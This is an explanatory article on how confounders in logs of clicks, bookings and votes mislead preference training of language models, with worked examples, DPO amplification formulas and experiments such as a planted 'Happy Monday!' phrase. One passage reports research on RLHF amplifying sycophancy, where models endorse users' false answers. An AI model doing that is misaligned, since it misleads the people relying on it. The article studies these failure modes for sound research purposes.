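# Confounding in observational logs used to train language models

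## Logs as training signal and what confounding means

Organisations that publish text usually record how readers respond to it. A news site knows which headlines drew clicks, and a rental platform knows which listings drew bookings. These records, called logs, build up in ordinary use, without anyone assigning texts at random. Logs are large and cheap to collect, which makes them attractive for training language models to write text that does well on measures such as clicks or bookings. The problem is confounding, which occurs when some factor, called a confounder, influences both which text appears and what outcome follows. A confounder can make a wording and a good result appear together in the log even though the wording did nothing to produce the result.

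Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, illustrates this with a model that writes Airbnb listing titles to increase reservations. Past listings with "affordable" in the title may show higher booking rates, but they are also cheaper, and cheaper listings get booked more often whatever their titles. A model trained naively on these records can learn to treat the word as a way to increase bookings for any listing. When asked for a title for a luxury riverside property, it offers "Affordable log chalet – perfect for solo travelers". The title is wrong for the property, and the logged bookings are not evidence that the word would help sell it. If the log also omits price, then price is a hidden factor, meaning a confounder that the log does not record.

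### From a log to a training signal

A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further toward texts that somebody prefers, which requires a signal of which texts are better. A log of texts and their outcomes can supply that signal. The trainer can use each outcome as the reward for its text, or take two texts written for the same purpose and mark the one with the higher outcome as preferred.

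*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a model to rewrite advertisers' copy using historical click-through rates (clicks divided by views). Advertisers had long used a Meta tool that ran several texts for one ad while the image, title and targeting stayed the same. The team used these records to train one model to predict the click rate of a single text and another to pick the higher-clicking text of a pair. The single-text model was worse at ranking similar texts, which was the task that mattered. Comparing texts within one ad also removes much of the confounding, because a popular product or a striking photograph raises the click rates of both texts similarly. Some confounding may remain because Meta's delivery system favours the variants that perform best, so two texts for the same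 ad may have reached different people at different times.

Learning from pairs requires a rule that ties a preference between two texts to a score for each one. Most trainers use the Bradley-Terry model. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it reads:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = exp(r(x, y1)) / (exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2)))

The prompt x might be a description of the property, y1 and y2 are two candidate texts, and r is the score, or reward. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is one half when the scores are equal, about 73 per cent when the gap is 1, and about 88 per cent when the gap is 2. Anything that raises both scores by the same amount cancels, so pairs from within one ad are safer than pairs that combine two properties at different prices.

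A reward model is a network that computes r. It is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network until the preferred text in each logged pair tends to score higher than the other. If the log instead records an outcome for each text, the trainer fits the network to predict that outcome.

In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes texts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward those that scored well. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops its output from collapsing into a few high-scoring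 answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in the same paper, does not use a separate reward model. The optimal model for the penalised problem determines the rewards up to a constant for each prompt, so a ratio of its probabilities to the starting model's can replace r in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then raises the probability of each preferred text relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

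All of these methods use the ranking in the log without correcting it. If cheap flats outsell expensive ones and only the cheap ones have "affordable" in the title, the word gets a high score. The KL penalty limits how much that score can change the language model, but it doesn't correct the score.

### Potential outcomes and the causal graph

The rental platform needs to know how many bookings the word "affordable" itself brings in. Statisticians express this using potential outcomes, the outcomes a listing would have under each possible title. Y(1) is the outcome if the title contains "affordable" and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not, with the price, the photographs and everything else that preceded the title unchanged. The causal effect of the word on that listing is Y(1) − Y(0). But the listing went out with only one title, so the log contains one of these outcomes and the other is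 permanently missing. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, conclude that the effect on a single case generally can't be determined. Analysts therefore estimate the average effect over a population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average.

Comparing raw averages can get even the sign of that effect wrong. In one of the textbook's examples, heart transplants go mostly to patients with the most severe heart conditions. Even if a transplant lowers a patient's risk of death to 0.7 times what it would be without one, hospital records could show a risk among recipients 1.1 times that of other patients, because the recipients were sicker to begin with. A log of listings could make a helpful phrase look harmful in the same way, if owners save it for rooms that are hard to let.

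A causal graph makes such a story explicit. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another represents the assumption that the first directly influences the second. In *The role of causal reasoning and directed acyclic graphs in multivariable regression*, Donati, Lillo-Araya and colleagues (2026) point out that a missing arrow is also an assumption, namely that no direct influence exists. The graph of a confounded log needs three nodes and three arrows.

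- Hidden factor → text: a low price leads the owner to write "affordable".
- Hidden factor → outcome: a low price leads guests to book.
- Text → outcome: the word leads guests to book.

The arrow from text to outcome represents the causal effect. The log mixes this effect with the contribution of a backdoor path, which runs from the text back to the price and then forward to the booking. A randomised experiment chooses which text each person sees by chance alone, which removes the arrow from the hidden factor to the text and so closes the backdoor path.

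Logs of language-model use have the same structure. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries generously. Differences in the models' logged ratings would then partly reflect differences between their users. In coding, a project's difficulty can affect both which assistant a developer chooses and whether the patch works.

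Other variables can look just like a confounder in the data because they are also associated with both the text and the outcome. One example is a mediator, which lies on the causal path from the text to the outcome. If a listing's title affects how many people open it, and some of those people book, then page views are a mediator. The distinction matters for adjustment, which means comparing texts only among cases that share the same value of some variable, or correcting for differences in it. Adjusting for price is right, but adjusting for page views is a mistake if the aim is to measure the title's total effect, because comparing listings with equal views leaves out the bookings that came from the title attracting more views.

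A collider is a variable that two others both influence. Suppose the platform features listings that have either a catchy title or beautiful photographs. Among featured listings, those with dull titles will tend to have beautiful photographs, and because beautiful photographs increase bookings, dull titles will seem more effective than they are. This false association appears when an analyst adjusts for whether a listing was featured, or when the log contains only featured listings.

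Timing helps to distinguish confounders from mediators and colliders. A confounder has to precede both the text and the outcome, as *Causal evidence in health decision making* notes. Page views and featuring come after the title, so neither can be a confounder. Automated procedures that choose variables by statistical criteria alone risk including mediators and colliders, as Donati and colleagues warn, so the analyst has to know how the log was produced.

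### Two objectives

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, gave an early statement of what this implies for language models. They were concerned with data in which each text carries its own number, such as Reddit upvotes or Amazon ratings. Let X be the text and Y the reader's response. The associational objective is to find a language model whose texts have a high value of

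E[Y | X]

which is the average outcome among the people who actually read text X. The causal objective is to find a model whose texts have a high value of

E[Y(x)]

which is the average outcome if everyone in the population received text x. Lin and colleagues define the value of a language model as the average of E[Y(x)] over the texts it writes, and they propose a training method, causal preference optimisation, that estimates this value from randomised data.

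Their example of the gap is hate speech. People who use it are more likely to engage with hateful posts and to rate them highly. Such posts can therefore have higher ratings in a log than the whole population would give them, and a model that maximises E[Y | X] may keep some of the hate speech that its trainers wanted it to unlearn.

E[Y | X] is the right quantity for pure prediction. A forecaster predicting next month's bookings should treat "affordable" as a useful clue, since it signals a low price. But E[Y | X] becomes misleading when a model uses it to choose the words, because adding "affordable" to a title doesn't change the price.

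### When the objectives agree

The log's averages equal the causal ones if consistency, no unobserved confounding, and overlap all hold. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states these conditions for preference data and shows that under them an observed association has a causal interpretation.

Consistency means that the outcome in the log is the potential outcome of the text recorded there. It fails when one label covers several different things. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forum that records whether a post carried a female icon but not whether the icon was red or blue. If colour affects the number of likes, "the outcome with a female icon" has no single value. Consistency also fails if the text on one item changes the outcome of another, which statisticians call interference.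 This is a concern for a platform about to have one model write all its titles, because a word that stands out when one listing in fifty uses it may have no effect when every listing does.

No unobserved confounding means that the log records every factor needed to adjust for common causes of the text and the outcome. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a chatbot whose users write the prompts and then judge the answers. Medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. If the log doesn't record which users are experts, jargon looks popular in general, and a reward model can learn to favour it for lay users too.

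Overlap means that each text feature (a word, a tone, a length) could have been present or absent in every kind of circumstance. Equivalently, the propensity, which is the probability that the feature appears given the circumstances, is always above 0 and below 1. If no owner of a luxury property ever wrote "affordable", the log contains no evidence about how the word affects luxury bookings, and any score for a luxury title that includes it is extrapolation. An analyst can also destroy overlap by accident. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) considers product reviews in which the feature of interest is a positive or negative word such as "loved" or "hated". An analyst who compares only reviews that match in every respect, including those words, cannot measure the words' effect because they never differ between the reviews being compared.

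Feder and colleagues use a short derivation to show what each condition contributes. Let T be 1 if a title has the word and 0 if it does not, and let C be the recorded circumstances, such as the price band. They want to find E[Y(1)], the average outcome if every title had the word.

1. Split the average by price band, which gives E[Y(1) | C = c] for each band c, weighted by the share of listings in it.
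2. Within a band, look only at listings that had the word: E[Y(1) | C = c, T = 1]. The absence of unobserved confounding permits this, since among listings in the same band the presence of the word then carries no information about how well a listing would do with it.
3. Replace Y(1) with the recorded outcome Y, which consistency allows. Overlap guarantees that every band contains listings with the word, so that there is an average to take.

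The result is

E[Y(1)] = average over c of E[Y | C = c, T = 1]

and everything on the right-hand side is in the log. If nothing confounds the text and the outcome at all, C is unnecessary and E[Y | X] equals E[Y(x)] directly. If recorded factors do confound them, the two agree only after adjustment.

Randomisation ensures overlap and the absence of confounding by design, because a coin toss that picks the title is unrelated to the price. It does not ensure consistency, because a randomised test of icons that ignored their colour would have the same flaw as the forum's log. Without randomisation, an analyst can check overlap for recorded factors by counting cases, but cannot check whether hidden factors confound the comparison. Hernán and Robins explain that this second check would require knowing how the listings without the word would have done with it, a potential outcome that nobody observed.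 Recording more variables makes the absence of confounding more plausible but cannot prove it, so the case for it has to rest on knowledge of how people came to write what they wrote.

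## How a hidden factor becomes a learned preference

An invented log of 1,000 rental listings, half cheap and half luxury, illustrates the process. The outcome is the booking rate, the share of a listing's available nights that guests book. Price is the only confounder, so comparing listings within a price band gives the causal effect of putting "affordable" in the title. The word has no effect on the booking rate for cheap listings and lowers the rate by 0.05 for luxury listings, perhaps because guests doubt the quality.

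| Price band | Listings with "affordable" | Their booking rate | Listings without it | Their booking rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 400 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Luxury | 50 | 0.15 | 450 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| All | 450 | 0.4611 | 550 | 0.2545 | +0.207 |

The word never raises a listing's booking rate, yet listings with the word have an average rate 0.207 higher than those without it. Cheap listings make up 89 per cent of those with the word and only 18 per cent of those without it, so the raw gap mostly reflects the difference between cheap and luxury properties.

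If the log omits the price, the best predictions a reward model trained on the titles can make are 0.461 for a title with the word and 0.255 for a title without it. Those predictions would mislead the owner of a luxury property, who would lose 0.05 by adding the word.

### Splitting the raw gap

A short derivation splits the raw gap into the part the word caused and the part it did not. As before, T marks whether the title has the word, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the potential outcomes.

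1. The raw gap is E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0].
2. By consistency, the gap equals E[Y(1) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0].
3. Subtract and add E[Y(0) | T = 1], the average rate that the listings with the word would have had without it.

The result is

raw gap = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1] + (E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0])

The first term is the average effect of the word on the 450 listings that have it. The word has no effect on 400 of them and lowers the booking rate of the other 50 by 0.05, so the average is −0.006. The second term is the baseline difference, the gap that would exist between the two groups even if no title had the word. In that case, the listings that now have it would have booked at a rate of 0.467 and the others at 0.255, a difference of 0.212. The two terms add up to the raw gap of 0.207, allowing for rounding.

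The identity assumes only consistency, so it holds whatever the confounders are. But the log contains only the sum of the two parts, and we can separate them in the example only because we assumed that price is the sole confounder.

If the outcome depends on the text feature and the hidden factor in a linear way, the bias has a simple formula. Let U be the hidden factor and suppose that

Y = a + bT + cU + noise

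where the noise is unrelated to T and U. An analyst who regresses Y on T alone gets, on average,

b + c × d

where d is the average of U among texts with the feature minus its average among texts without it. Statisticians call c × d the omitted-variable bias. It disappears if the hidden factor has no influence on the outcome (c = 0) or is equally common in both groups (d = 0). In the listings, let U be 1 for a cheap property and 0 for a luxury one. Among listings without the word, being cheap adds 0.30 to the booking rate, so c is 0.30. The shares of cheap properties, 0.889 and 0.182, differ by 0.707. The product is 0.212, the same baseline difference as before.

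The same bias can affect evaluation, because a test set drawn from the log shares its hidden factors. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) argue that established methods for handling changes between training data and later use account only for observed variables. Bias from unobserved variables can distort both the evaluation and optimisation of a language model.

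### Why a larger log does not help

Random error shrinks as a log grows, but neither c nor d depends on the number of listings. Suppose 1,000 listings give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.147 to 0.267 for the raw gap. With 100,000 listings in the same proportions, the interval is ten times narrower, about 0.201 to 0.213. The larger log makes the analyst much more confident in an estimate that has the wrong sign. The interval measures how much the raw gap might vary between logs drawn in the same way, and those logs would all have the same confounding.

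More data can help a method that corrects for confounders. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) compared causal and ordinary predictive reward models trained on past records of prompts and their results. The causal model's advantage grew with the amount of data, although it needed a certain volume before it outperformed the predictive one. But such a method can only correct for confounders that were recorded, so adding more listings without prices would not let it correct for price.

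### How optimisation enlarges the error

Fine-tuning can turn a modest error in the score into a large change in what the model writes. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy (the model's probabilities for each text, given the prompt) is a reweighted copy of the starting model:

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to study why language models often agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human feedback. Their β is the inverse of the β used here, where a larger value means a stronger penalty.

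Suppose that every title with "affordable" scores higher than every title without it by the same amount, Δ, and that titles are otherwise equal. Add up the probabilities of the titles with the word and divide by the total for the titles without it. Z cancels, leaving

new odds = old odds × exp(Δ / β)

A starting model that follows the habits of the owners in the log puts the word in 10 per cent of luxury titles, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the reward model's input leaves out the price, Δ is 0.207. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of exp(0.207/0.1), or about 7.9, and the word appears in 47 per cent of luxury titles. A reward model that takes the price into account and learns the true effect of −0.05 multiplies the odds by 0.61, and the share falls to about 6 per cent.

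| Penalty strength β | Luxury titles with the word, price left out | Luxury titles with the word, price included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 4% |

The second column would look like success to the person running the training. At β = 0.1, the average predicted booking rate of luxury titles rises from 0.275 to 0.351, while the true rate falls from 0.195 to 0.177. A stronger penalty limits the damage but also discourages any wording that really helps.

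The calculation assumes that the reward model has no other information about the price. In practice, a prompt that mentions a marble bathroom reveals much about the price, and a reward model that reads the prompt could learn that "affordable" goes with low booking rates among such properties. The bias is then smaller because price is only partly hidden.

How much a feature's frequency can change also depends on the starting model. Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to both a measure of the reward gap and p(1 − p), where p is the feature's frequency in the starting model. If the starting model put "affordable" in only 1 per cent of luxury titles, the same scores would raise it to about 7 per cent. A feature that the starting model almost never produces therefore stays fairly rare at first, but repeated rounds of training, each starting from the previous round's model,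 would remove this limit.

Real titles differ in more than one word, so the scores of the two groups overlap. Shapira and colleagues find that under weak optimisation, the difference in average reward determines whether a feature becomes more common. Under strong optimisation, rare texts with extremely high rewards can outweigh that difference and reverse the effect. An analyst who compares only average scores may therefore miss a feature that becomes more common when a weak penalty allows strong optimisation.

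The same thing can happen without further training of the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If the price-free reward model assigns the scores, any candidate with "affordable" beats any without it, so the chosen title contains the word whenever at least one candidate does. That happens 57 per cent of the time with eight candidates and 81 per cent with sixteen.

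Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement with the mistake more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This bias comes from what human raters like and need not involve a hidden factor. But the amplification depends only on the scores, so it applies equally to scores that confounding has distorted.

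They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops a feature from becoming more common, which is to subtract an amount from the score of every text that has the feature. In the luxury example, subtracting 0.207 would hold the word at 10 per cent. This prevents amplification but still leaves the word more common than the true effect would justify, and it only works for a feature that somebody already suspects and can detect.

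### The Monday experiment

Loghmani tested whether this happens in practice, using Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about university life where users vote on answers. Answers posted on Mondays scored higher on average than those posted on Fridays. This is probably because more people visit and vote early in the week, rather than because Monday's answers are better. Question scores followed a similar weekly pattern, and they rose and fell with page views.

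Loghmani then added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer written on a Monday. The votes were already in, so the phrase could not have affected the scores. It is associated with high scores only through the day of the week.

The data contained 33,194 short answers to 14,319 questions, and 4,937 of the answers were from a Monday. Loghmani set aside 5,000 questions for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers, and 3,000 for testing. The remaining questions supplied 11,886 pairs of answers to the same question, with the higher-scoring answer marked as preferred. Among pairs with exactly one answer from a Monday, that answer was preferred in 958 and rejected in 887.

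Loghmani applied supervised fine-tuning to SmolLM2-Instruct, a small language model with 360 million parameters, and then trained it on the pairs with DPO at β = 0.1. The supervised and DPO models each had 25 runs, from five training seeds with five text-generation seeds each. The base model needed no training, so it had five runs. In each run, the model answered all 3,000 held-out questions.

| Model | Answers with "Happy" | Answers with "Monday" |
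|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.13% | 0.07% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.69% | 9.05% |
| DPO | 21.22% | 11.78% |

The supervised model used "Happy" in 13.7 per cent of its answers, roughly as often as the phrase appeared in its training data. DPO raised the rate to 21.2 per cent. A preference of 52 to 48 in the training pairs was enough to produce this increase. In the Bradley-Terry model, 958 wins against 887 correspond to a reward gap of only 0.077. With a β of 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of using the phrase by exp(0.077/0.1), or about 2.2, which would raise the rate from 13.7 to about 26 per cent. The observed rate is somewhat lower but of the same order.

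The evidence is weaker on where that preference came from. If Monday answers had no advantage, a split at least as uneven as 958 to 887 would occur by chance about one time in ten, and more often if pairs from the same question tend to agree. The imbalance that DPO amplified may have been partly luck. Chance imbalances are also a risk, because DPO treats them the same way as confounded ones. Another run with the phrase added to a random seventh of the answers would have helped distinguish chance from confounding.

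The rise in "Monday" was also smaller, at 2.7 points, and at least 9 per cent of the DPO answers contained "Happy" without "Monday", so the full planted phrase spread less than its first word. Loghmani reports both increases as statistically significant (p = 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and p = 0.0034). These tests overstate the certainty because they treat the 25 runs as independent, although each group of five comes from the same trained model.

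The experiment shows that ordinary preference training can make a model use a phrase more often even when the phrase had no effect on the outcome. Comparing answers to the same question doesn't fully prevent this, since the two answers can come from different days. But the experiment provides little evidence of how much training would change the use of natural wording. "Happy Monday!" is a fixed string in a fixed place and marks Monday answers perfectly, so it is unusually easy to learn. Natural markers of a hidden factor are usually less reliable, like "affordable", which one cheap listing in five lacks, or are spread over many small choices of tone and vocabulary. A model could learn them more slowly, and the change would be harder to notice than a misplaced greeting. Natural wording may also have a real effect on readers, which could partly justify an increase.

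### Whether more capable models escape the problem

SmolLM2-Instruct is very small by current standards, and researchers disagree about whether scale alone fixes causal confusion, the tendency of a model to treat a correlate of an outcome as its cause. Those who think it does point out that training text is full of causal knowledge, including textbooks that explain why correlation is not causation. People also learn most of their science by reading, and few have run a controlled trial. A capable model may well be able to explain that cheap listings are booked more often regardless of their titles.

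*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) offers some experimental support for this view. It found that systems trained only on passive data could learn strategies for discovering causes and use them once they could act, particularly when the data included explanations. The paper cautions that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners. A model that had learned such a strategy would try the same listing under two titles, but it cannot do this in a finished log.

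Another argument for scale is that a larger model trained on more data should rely less on spurious patterns, because it can learn a deeper explanation that fits all the data. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in models that learn video games by imitating human players. In a toy driving task, the model had to brake for an obstacle and ignore whether its own brake light had just been on, which was a good predictor of braking but not a reason for it. Deeper networks learned the right rule faster. In real games, models of up to 1.2 billion parameters scored better on a measure of causal reasoning as both model size and the amount of data increased.

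However, the obstacle was visible on the screen. Yue and colleagues' data contained moments when the brake light did not match the obstacle, and a better learner could use them. A log without prices has no such moments. "Affordable" predicts bookings in that log, so a model that ignored the word would fit the log worse, and training would make it rely on the word again. In Loghmani's headline study, larger models performed better, but models trained on randomised comparisons kept a similar lead at every size.

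Without prices, it is mathematically impossible to tell from the log alone whether the word itself raises bookings. On a second platform, owners could choose titles at random, and the word itself could raise the average booking rate from 0.255 to 0.461. If neither platform records prices, the two logs can contain exactly the same titles and booking rates. Any training method would then produce the same model from both, even though the word is useful on one platform and useless or harmful on the other. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) states the general point that different causal processes can generate identical observations and still respond differently to an intervention. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, 2021) shows that this also applies to neural networks, however large and expressive, and that they need assumptions about the causal structure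 in addition to the observations.

Adding logs from more platforms does not solve this problem unless something identifies the differences between platforms. Each platform has its own mix of properties and its own style of title, so each has its own baseline difference. Pooling the logs gives an average difference that may be wrong for every platform.

A capable model might instead infer the hidden factor, for example by using the vocabulary of a description to infer that a property is expensive. But a model working from a fixed log can't run experiments, so if the text contains no trace of price, season or photograph quality, it can't check whether one of them explains the gap. Its general knowledge can still make some explanations much more plausible than others, which helps an analyst decide what to record.

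Current evidence suggests that such help needs checking. In *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) gave GPT-5.3 174 causal questions with real data sets and descriptions of the variables. It named the right kind of research design in 81 per cent of cases but got every detail of the design right in only 38 per cent. Of the 108 failures, 42 left out variables the analysis had to adjust for. In another 24, the model mistook an observational study for a randomised trial, but all 24 came from one textbook data set, so the count may exaggerate how general the mistake is. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.3 and may do much better on questions like these, where the data include the necessary variables.

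Knowing about confounding does not protect a model during fine-tuning either. The DPO loss does not depend on how the model would answer a question about price, so a model could explain the "affordable" mistake correctly and still learn to make it.

Even correctly concluding that price accounts for much of the raw gap of 0.207 would not determine the size of the word's effect. If the baseline difference is 0.212, the word slightly lowers the booking rate of the listings that have it, but if the difference is 0.15, the word raises their booking rate by 0.057 and the platform should probably keep it. Determining which figure is right for this platform requires the missing prices, or some variation in the titles that was unrelated to price, because general knowledge about rentals is not enough.

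## Tracing and testing for hidden factors in a log

A log usually contains texts and outcomes but not the reasons behind them. Before training a model on a log, the analyst needs to find out how its records were produced, often by asking the people who wrote the texts and the engineers who decided where they appeared. The analyst can find most hidden factors by asking three questions about each kind of record.

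1. Who wrote the text, and what did they know? An owner who writes a listing title knows the price, the state of the property and how well it booked last year.
2. Who saw the text, and why? Guests reach a listing through searches, rankings and promotions. A listing shown mainly to people who are ready to book will do well under almost any title.
3. Who left an outcome, and why? A platform records every booking, but only some guests leave a rating.

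The answers become the nodes of the causal graph. The analyst draws an arrow from a factor to the text if the factor influenced the wording or helped decide which text appeared, and an arrow from the factor to the outcome if it would have influenced the outcome whatever the wording. When in doubt, it is safer to draw the arrow. A rental platform might end up with the following list.

| Factor | Influences the title? | Influences bookings? | In the log? | Role |
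|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Yes | Yes | No | Hidden factor |
| Season | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recorded confounder |
| Unexpected concert nearby | No | Yes | No | Noise |
| Title suggestion that software picks at random | Yes | Only through the title | Yes | Possible instrument |
| Page views | No, they come later | Yes | Yes | Mediator |

An instrument is a variable that influences which text appears, is unrelated to the hidden factors, and affects the outcome only through the text. Candidates are worth noting at this stage because they may be the only way to correct for an unrecorded factor.

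### Common routes

In the "affordable" example, confounding arises from what the author knows about the item, such as its price. It can also arise from what the author knows about earlier outcomes. Suppose owners rewrite a title after an unusually bad month. Bookings would probably recover anyway, since part of the bad month was bad luck, but the recovery comes after the change in the log, so the new wording can appear to have caused it. An analyst can check for this if the log dates every title change, but not if it keeps only the latest version.

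Timing and exposure matter even when writers have no special knowledge, as with the weekly cycle behind the Monday experiment. Loghmani adds that answers posted earlier may get more views and therefore more votes, but the Stack Exchange data count views only for whole questions, so nobody can check how many people saw each answer. Click rates also drifted from month to month on Upworthy, a site that tested several headlines for each story. The monthly averages in three separate subsets of the data had correlations of 96 to 97 per cent, so the drift was not chance. A major sporting event, for example, could bring in sports fans just as editors were writing more sports headlines. The site's overall traffic is a possible confounder, whereas the extra views that a headline attracts are a mediator.

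Votes and ratings can also reflect herding, because people can see earlier votes before casting their own. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured this on a news site where readers vote on comments. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to three groups. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received an automatic up-vote, 1,942 received a down-vote and 95,290 were left alone. The up-vote made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to vote positively and raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average. The down-vote attracted more negative votes, but other readers corrected it with positive ones, and the two effects cancelled out. MIT News reported that the herding appeared under the topics of politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT or general news.

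Taylor (2013) explains in a summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that the fake votes led more people to vote, but the team could not identify any particular type of voter they attracted. At least part of the effect came from changed opinions. A log of votes can therefore mislead even if the same kinds of people vote on everything.

A random first vote is unrelated to the wording, so by itself it adds noise rather than confounding. In an ordinary log, however, first votes are not random. If well-known authors share a style and have followers who up-vote them immediately, herding adds more votes to those of the followers, and the result looks like an effect of the style. Herding can also amplify a real effect of the text, as when a witty opening wins the first vote and others follow. Telling these cases apart requires the time of each vote and some record of who cast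 it.

Confounding also arises when users choose the model they then rate. In Jin and Syrgkanis's causal graph, a hidden user state, such as a taste for short prose, influences both the choice of model and the rating. They assume that this state does not directly affect the output, because a model generates its answer to a given prompt in the same way whoever is asking. The assumption is reasonable for a single answer but fails in a longer conversation, where the user's replies shape what the model writes next. Comparing ratings of similar outputs does not remove the bias, because short summaries come mostly from the model known for them, so their ratings come mostly from readers who like short summaries.

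Finally, chatbot users often write the prompts whose answers they judge. What a user wants then influences both the topic and their judgment of the answer. One study has measured how much this harms a reward model.

### When users judge answers to their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset with two parts. In the helpful part, people asked for assistance and picked the more helpful of two answers. In the harmless part, people tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and the less harmful answer is labelled as preferred. The study treats helpfulness and harmlessness as the aims of two kinds of user, so a user's aim is correlated with both the type of prompt and the standard used to judge the answers. An extended version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations of prompt type and standard, such as which answer to a provocative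 prompt is more helpful.

The researchers used these labels to control the strength of the confounding, set by ρ (rho), the probability that the type of prompt matches the user's aim. The two always match at ρ = 1, as in the original data, and are unrelated at ρ = 0.5. The researchers built six training sets with ρ from 0.5 to 1 and trained three designs of reward model on each. Each set had 30,000 pairs of answers, divided equally between the aims.

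- The base model receives the text and the user's aim together and outputs one score.
- The multihead model first turns the text into an internal summary without seeing the aim. It then passes the summary to one of two small networks, one for each aim.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the aim from the summary. Training pushes the summary to make this guess fail while still predicting preferences, so that it drops clues about the type of prompt that have no bearing on which answer is better.

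All three designs used fixed internal representations from Llama-3-8B, an open language model, and the researchers repeated each training run with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of unseen pairs each design ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

| ρ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 68.4 |
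| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 68.4 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 67.6 |
| 0.6 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 67.3 |
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 66.3 |

At ρ = 1, every design scored below 55 per cent on mismatched cases. An ordinary evaluation would have missed this failure, because a test set drawn from the same log would have contained only matched cases, on which the adversarial model scored 68.4 per cent. A difference of 2.6 points remains at ρ = 0.5, so confounding does not explain the whole 15-point difference. The synthetic labels may be noisier than the human ones, which could account for the remainder.

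The adversarial design helped once the training data contained some mismatches. At ρ = 0.8, it beat the base model by 4.6 points on mismatched cases. Adversarial training accounted for 2.7 of those points, and the separate networks accounted for the rest. At ρ = 0.5, where there was no link between aim and prompt to remove, adversarial training added only 0.8 points. More varied data helped as much as better design. The base model trained at ρ = 0.5 outperformed the adversarial model trained at ρ = 0.9, but not the one trained at ρ = 0.8.

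However, all three models received the user's aim as an input, so the aim was a recorded confounder in this study. The adversarial design also needs it to train its extra network. The failure at ρ = 1 was due to a lack of overlap, since no example showed a user who wanted helpfulness judging a provocative prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real logs seldom contain users' aims. They suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring aims from past interactions and demographic information. Either would have to start before the log is needed, because an analyst can't question users afterwards.

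### Problems that resemble confounding

A model can also learn the wrong preference from a log for reasons other than confounding, and these need different remedies. To tell the causes apart, it helps to ask whether the misleading pattern would persist if each person were shown text at random, and whether it would persist in a much larger log.

| Problem | Does randomising the text remove it? | Does a larger log remove it? |
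|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Yes | No |
| Selective feedback | No | No |
| Noise | No | Yes |
| Real but unwanted effect | No | No |

Selective feedback occurs when people respond to some texts more readily than to others, whatever their opinion of the texts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, consider chatbot logs that record whether a user copied an answer. People often copy a good factual answer into their notes but rarely a good reply in casual conversation. If users like 80 per cent of both, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5 per cent of the conversational ones, the copy rates are 40 and 4 per cent. A reward model trained on copies would learn that factual answers are ten times better. Assigning answers to users at random would not help, because the experiment would still measure the effect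 on copying rather than on whether users like the answers.

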